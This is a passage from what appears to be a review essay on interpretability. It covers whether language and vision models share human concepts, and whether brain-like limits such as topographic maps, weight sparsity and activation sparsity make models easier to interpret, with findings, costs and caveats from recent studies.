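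According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues gave the task to ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The dimensions derived from the models' choices were similar to those derived from people's choices, and to activity in brain areas that respond to faces and places. The method requires the dimensions to be sparse and non-negative for both people and models. The dimensions may therefore be tidy partly because of the analysis, but the analysis wouldn't make the models' choices agree with people's.

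*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. Each model made 35,000 similarity judgements about 128 of the objects. Larger models tended to agree with people more. Agreement had a correlation of 0.45 with parameter count, 0.54 with the width of the model's internal representation and 0.33 with the amount of training text. If loosening the limit on width made concepts less human, wider models should have agreed with people less.

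When the researchers considered all the factors together, width still mattered but the total number of parameters had no clear effect of its own. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor. The findings were similar for 213 emotion words. These are correlations across existing models, so they can't prove that width or instruction tuning causes the agreement.

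More capable models don't always agree more with people, however. GPT-5.4 agreed with people less than some open models with much lower benchmark scores. FastText, a far smaller system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, did notably well. This suggests that text contains much of the structure in human similarity judgments, and that even a simple model can learn it.

Text leaves out some of the information in human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that language models' representations fell short of the noise ceiling of about 68 percent when predicting people's odd-one-out choices, and differed from people's on some visual dimensions. But in Studdiford and colleagues' comparison, learning from images as well as text was associated with lower agreement with people when other factors were held constant, though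 they tested few such models.

*Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reviews evidence that human similarity judgments also depend on context. Among a lion, a house cat and a sofa, the sofa is the odd one out if they are grouped by kind, but the lion is the odd one out if they are grouped by what belongs in a living room. A model whose judgments differ from people's may therefore have the same concepts but be applying them in a different context.

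Larger language models also tend to predict brain responses to language better than smaller ones, according to several studies reviewed in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025). But larger models have more dimensions, which can by itself improve the predictions of a map fitted from model to brain activity. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Similarity judgements are better evidence of the effect of size, because the researchers fitted the same number of dimensions to every model's choices.

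### A different code or a different concept

When an AI system scores poorly on similarity to a brain, it may have a different concept, or it may have the same concept in a different code. Liu, Issa and colleagues prove that RSA and linear prediction mix the two together. Suppose two networks each represent the same n features with m units, using unrelated random mixtures. Their expected RSA score is roughly

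m / (m + n + 1)

For 1,000 features and 100 units, the score is only 0.09, even though the networks share every feature. By the same calculation, two networks with 500 units each that share only half of their 1,000 features would score about 0.17, so they would look more alike despite having less in common.

Real networks probably don't use completely unrelated mixtures of features, so the effect should be smaller. When Liu, Issa and colleagues compared the vision models DINO and CLIP, similarity usually rose after a sparse autoencoder separated the features. A flexible linear map can cause the opposite error, making representations look more similar than they are.

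A better test of a concept is how a system sorts new cases. If a model has our concept of a cup, it should agree with people about unfamiliar cups and near misses such as vases, whatever code it uses. A model can also share a concept with people while relying on different evidence. A person may recognise a cow by its shape and a network by its colouring, yet they may agree about nearly every animal. But a network that fails to recognise a cow on a beach, like the grass detector described earlier, has a different category in practice.

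*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) measures models' agreement with people in three ways: which parts of an image a model uses, which objects it treats as broadly similar, and which images it treats as similar in detail. Models that agreed with people on broad similarity tended to have features that people could interpret. Agreement about image regions showed no clear relationship with interpretability, although the correlations were very uncertain. Linsley and colleagues' maps of image regions are therefore weak evidence about concepts. Reznik and colleagues' comparison of robust classifiers with people is more direct evidence, and it suggests that some category boundaries differ.

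Even that difference can't be attributed to a missing limit, because none of these studies compared two networks trained on the same data, one with a brain-like limit and one without. For everyday objects, the evidence suggests that language models' judgements become more human-like as the models grow, at least over the range tested. Divergence is more plausible for systems that learn from raw sensor readings, without human text or labels, because they can't pick up human concepts from their data.

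## Adding brain-like limits to AI systems to make them easier to interpret

If limited resources give a brain's neurons clear roles, imposing similar limits on an AI model might make its units easier to interpret. Earlier sections offer some support for this. Requiring nonnegative firing and penalising activity can lead each neuron to code for one variable, and penalising distance brings neurons with similar roles together. Whittington and Dorrell note that nonnegativity and energy efficiency also make artificial networks easier to interpret, and suggest that the brain may be more interpretable than people often think.

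The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to recover the algorithms inside a trained network from its units and weights. They look for circuits, sets of units and connections that together carry out a task. Superposition makes circuits hard to find in ordinary language models, because a typical unit responds to many unrelated things. But even a network in which every unit has a clear role could use different categories from the ones people use.

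### Shorter connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, tried the most literal version of the proposal, which they call brain-inspired modular training. They gave every unit a position in space and trained the network to minimise

prediction error + λ Σ |w| d

where w is the strength of a connection, d is its length and λ sets the weight of the penalty. (A similar term covers the units' biases.) Ordinary training can leave two units that exchange signals stuck far apart. So every few hundred steps, the procedure also swapped pairs of units within a layer, along with all their connections, if this shortened the wiring. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

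One network had to calculate x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs. It formed two separate parts, one for each formula, which were obvious in a drawing of its connections. Another network learned to combine permutations of four objects. Only nine of its input units stayed active, and one of these marked whether a permutation was even or odd, a distinction mathematicians also use.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark judged interpretability mainly by looking at drawings of a network's wiring, but these drawings weren't very stable. In a network that learned to add numbers modulo 59, changing the starting weights by about one millionth produced quite different wiring in the later layers. A tidy circuit that depends on such small differences in starting weights is weak evidence that other systems would develop the same circuit.

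*Growing Brains* (2023) applied the method to recurrent networks that learned 20 simple cognitive tasks. These are still small problems, and Liu, Gan and Tegmark say it is unclear whether the method works on larger ones.

### Maps in language models

Topographic language models use spatial rules like those that produced maps in vision networks. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed the 784 units of each layer of a small language model on a 28-by-28 grid. To the usual loss for predicting the next word, they added a penalty for each layer:

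½ (1 − corr(r, d))

Here r lists how strongly the activity of each pair of units correlates, d lists how close together the units in each pair are, and corr is the correlation between the two lists. The penalty is 0 if the lists have a perfect positive correlation and 1 if they have a perfect negative correlation.

The model developed clusters of units that preferred nouns or verbs. Rathi and colleagues measured clustering with Moran's I, which is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 when neighbouring units are nearly always alike. The model scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for the same model without the penalty. As in human brain scans, clusters appeared for concrete words but hardly at all for abstract ones. Blurring the maps to imitate a brain scan raised the score of the model without the penalty to 0.60, so some of the order in a map can come from the imaging method.

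The penalty made the model's predictions slightly worse. On new text, they were about as uncertain as a choice among 22 equally likely words or word fragments, compared with 19 for the control. The penalized model scored five points lower than the control on a grammar test but three points higher on a set of language-understanding tasks.

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) arranged a layer's weights on a sheet and rewarded similarity between the sheet and a blurred copy of itself. Language models with 125 million parameters trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones or slightly worse on the same grammar test. Neighbouring units became partly redundant, so the researchers could shrink the sheets by 80 percent, removing 19 percent of one model's parameters, with little loss of performance.

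Redundancy is useful for compression, but it doesn't obviously make a model easier to interpret. Among these networks, those with stronger topography had activity of lower effective dimension. If a layer still has to represent as many features, those features will overlap more. Deb and colleagues describe their models as more interpretable, but their experiments measured performance, efficiency and resemblance to brains rather than how well anyone could explain what a unit does.

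In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) worked at a much larger scale. They took an existing model that handles images, sound and text, projected all its layers onto a single sheet, and fine-tuned it on about 4,500 videos with a spatial penalty. Switching off the 10 percent of vision units most selective for faces nearly eliminated the model's ability to identify faces but left its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects mostly intact.

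The spatial penalty may not explain much of this impressive control. A version trained without the penalty reproduced the response profiles of human brain areas about as well. AlKhamissi and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers can find and switch off selective units in ordinary models. The map puts these units in one place, which makes them easier to target, but the face-selective ones are not pure face units, since their selectivity for faces was only about a third of a standard deviation.

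A map can also be neat without matching the categories people look for. *Topoformer* (2025) describes a language model that uses local connections to form maps. When Rathi and colleagues tested it on nouns and verbs, its map was more clustered than TopoLM's (0.66 compared with 0.48), but only about 11 percent of its units reliably preferred either kind of word. This may be because the model has spatial limits only in its attention layers, which mainly relate words to one another, and the test used one or two words at a time.

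### Fewer connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the number of connections instead of their length. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit until, in the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. A unit with 2,000 possible inputs would then have about two. They wanted to reduce superposition rather than copy a brain, but the fly's Kenyon cells also have few inputs.

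To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model's loss at a fixed target, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

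The quotation-mark circuit needs only nine connections. One unit detects the opening mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double marks. An attention head then carries that information to the end of the quoted text.

Another circuit allowed a stronger test, which also revealed a weakness in models without the limit. The model with the limit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause errors. It did, and ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

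In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights. They removed a weight, found the text on which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. For a rule to count as good, this had to recover at least 75 percent of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else could recover no more than 25 percent. The rule also had to work reliably on new text.

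The closest comparison is between a sparse model and an ordinary one with the same architecture, both trained on the same collection of simple stories. Reliable short rules explained 9.6 percent of the nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. OpenAI's sparse code model reached 15 percent. The relative improvement is large, but most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still lack such a rule.

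A circuit can also be easy to understand but wrong. The LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicated Gao and colleagues' main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't reflect the model's real computations. One possible cause is that the search keeps any set of units that does the task, even one that does it differently from the full model. Gao and colleagues found that removing a circuit's units severely damages performance, which shows that the units matter but doesn't confirm every step of the explanation. They acknowledge that their test of faithfulness is imperfect.

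### Fewer active units

The two-neuron argument is a reason to limit activity as well as connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit activity in a language model by setting negative values in the hidden part of each layer to zero and then keeping only the K most active units. Their main model, trained on short children's stories, has five layers with 8,192 hidden units each, and at most eight units per layer are active at a time.

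To score a unit, they showed a language model the passages that activated it most and asked for a description. The language model then used that description alone to judge which of 20 new passages would activate the unit. Guessing would give 50 percent:

| Model | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|
| **Eight active units, 8,192 hidden units** | 86.6 |
| **No limit, 8,192 hidden units** | 66.7 |
| **No limit, same prediction loss** | 60.5 |

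The first two rows have the same width and the same training text, so the limit on activity accounts for most of the improvement.

In the reverse experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained an ordinary, more compact layer to reproduce what a sparse layer does. Each unit in the compact layer mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's units. Because the text and the function to be learned stayed the same, the mixing came from fitting that function into fewer units.

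However, children's stories contain a limited range of concepts, and eight active units might not be enough for legal or scientific text. Gao and colleagues also trained their models on a narrow source, Python code. Repeating these experiments on several kinds of text would show how much the best limit depends on the environment statistics.

The case for special training also depends on how hard ordinary units are to interpret. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its hidden units as with features from sparse autoencoders. This is compatible with the low scores above, because a task can depend on only a few units even if each unit also does other things.

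### Where the complexity goes

Limiting one part of a network can make another part more complex. In Korznikov and colleagues' model, 8,192 hidden units pass their outputs through a channel of 256 numbers. By the bound in the previous section, some of the units' directions must overlap by about 0.06 or more. The hidden units are easier to interpret, but the signals between layers are still in superposition.

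Weight-sparse models have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues found that concepts in the more complex circuits are often spread over several units that also have other functions. Units can also carry information in how active they are, so describing when such a unit is active explains only part of what it does. In the bracket circuit, for example, stronger activity means deeper nesting.

A soft penalty can hide the mixing of meanings within a unit instead of removing it. Korznikov and colleagues cite the softmax linear unit, an earlier design that reduces average activity. Such a unit may seem to have a single meaning because its other responses are faint, but later layers can still use them.

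### Training on human judgements

Unlike these limits, the training method in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) directly rewards a model for sharing people's concepts. The researchers fitted a "teacher" model to people's choices in the odd-one-out task, used it to generate judgements about a much larger set of images, and trained other vision models to match those judgements.

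In this kind of training, the probability that a model groups a and b together, leaving c as the odd one out, is

exp(sₐᵦ) / [exp(sₐᵦ) + exp(sₐ꜀) + exp(sᵦ꜀)]

where s is the similarity between two items in the model's representation. If a lion and a house cat have a similarity of 3, and their similarities to a banjo are 1 and 0, the model picks the banjo 84 percent of the time. Training adjusts the similarities until these probabilities match the target. In terms of the general formula, it changes the objective L and leaves the constraints C alone.

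The trained models agreed better with people on new judgements, from fine distinctions between similar objects to broad ones such as animal versus vehicle. They also did better on several tests of learning from few examples and handling unfamiliar images.

This method makes a model's concepts more like human ones, but there is no reason to expect it to make single units easier to interpret, because rotating the activity leaves the similarities unchanged. Preventing units from having negative activity, by contrast, can favour one rotation over another.

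The evidence that brain-like limits alone make concepts more human-like is weak. TopoLM predicted recordings of the human language system slightly less well than its control (0.78 compared with 0.80). In AlKhamissi and colleagues' model, the spatial penalty made no significant difference to predictions in 11 of 12 visual areas and a negligible difference in the other. Margalit and colleagues found an improvement, but they trained their vision network from scratch. AlKhamissi and colleagues started from a finished model and trained the new one to reproduce that model's outputs, which left little room for the new model's concepts to change.

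A high readability score also doesn't mean that a concept is one that people use. Gao and colleagues report a unit that responds to whatever follows a single quotation mark. This is easy to describe, but few people would think of it as a category.

Researchers could compare the two methods directly by training four versions of one model, one with a limit on activity, one with human judgements, one with both and one with neither. If the argument from rotation is right, the limit should mainly improve the descriptions of single units, and the judgements should mainly improve agreement with people. Even then, judgements about pictures of objects would provide little evidence about whether a model shares our concept of harm or consent.

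### Cost and current practice

The methods differ greatly in how far researchers have scaled them and in what they cost:

| Limit | Largest scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Connection length** | Small networks, including a two-layer transformer | Digit accuracy fell from 98.5 to 98.0 percent, but error on one formula rose elevenfold |
| **Spatial map** | About 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | No measurable loss of performance |
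| **Number of connections** | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation for the same ability |
| **Number of active units** | Five layers of 8,192 hidden units | Eight times as many hidden units for the same loss |

The spatial penalty has scaled furthest, but it has the weakest evidence of making computations easier to understand. Limiting the number of connections has the best evidence but is by far the most expensive. If an ordinary training run cost $100 million (an invented figure), training a sparse model of the same ability would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. One of the OpenAI researchers calls this "a terrible cost" in the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, but accepts it because sparsity makes the circuits so clean.

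Gao and colleagues could improve both ability and interpretability by widening a model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed. But they had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that this remains difficult. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes models with about 416 million parameters, trained to predict steps in computer-checked proofs. The sparsest kept 10 percent of its weights, or about 42 million, which is a much looser limit than one weight in 1,000.

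Limiting the number of active units seems more practical. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that cutting active units from 64 to 8 without increasing the loss requires a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. They note that some large models already widen their layers with little extra computation by running only part of the network for each word. However, their estimate comes from small models, and in the widest and sparsest of these, almost 23 percent of the hidden units were never or rarely active.

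Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to match the most capable models. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which then became much more likely to close the text with the other type of mark. A test on another task had a weaker effect. They also propose sparse models for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

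AI companies mostly try to interpret models they have already trained without brain-like limits. Fully explaining these models has become a less immediate goal, and some interpretability researchers, including Anthropic's team, have shifted towards more practical safety work.

This makes it less likely that a leading company will soon pay for a frontier model with brain-like limits. Small models with such limits could still be useful for checking the tools that companies apply to ordinary models. These checks matter because a tool can match a model's behaviour while obscuring how the model produces it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this problem in a toy model whose true workings the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder, a popular tool, replaced computations of several steps with sums of single steps.

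Korznikov and colleagues similarly used their sparse model to test two interpretability tools. They knew exactly what each hidden unit added to a layer's output, so they could measure how well the tools recovered it. A sparse autoencoder, which learns only from the layer's output, found directions with an average similarity of 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict the output from the layer's input, reached 0.71. Researchers could also check other interpretability tools against units whose roles are already clear.
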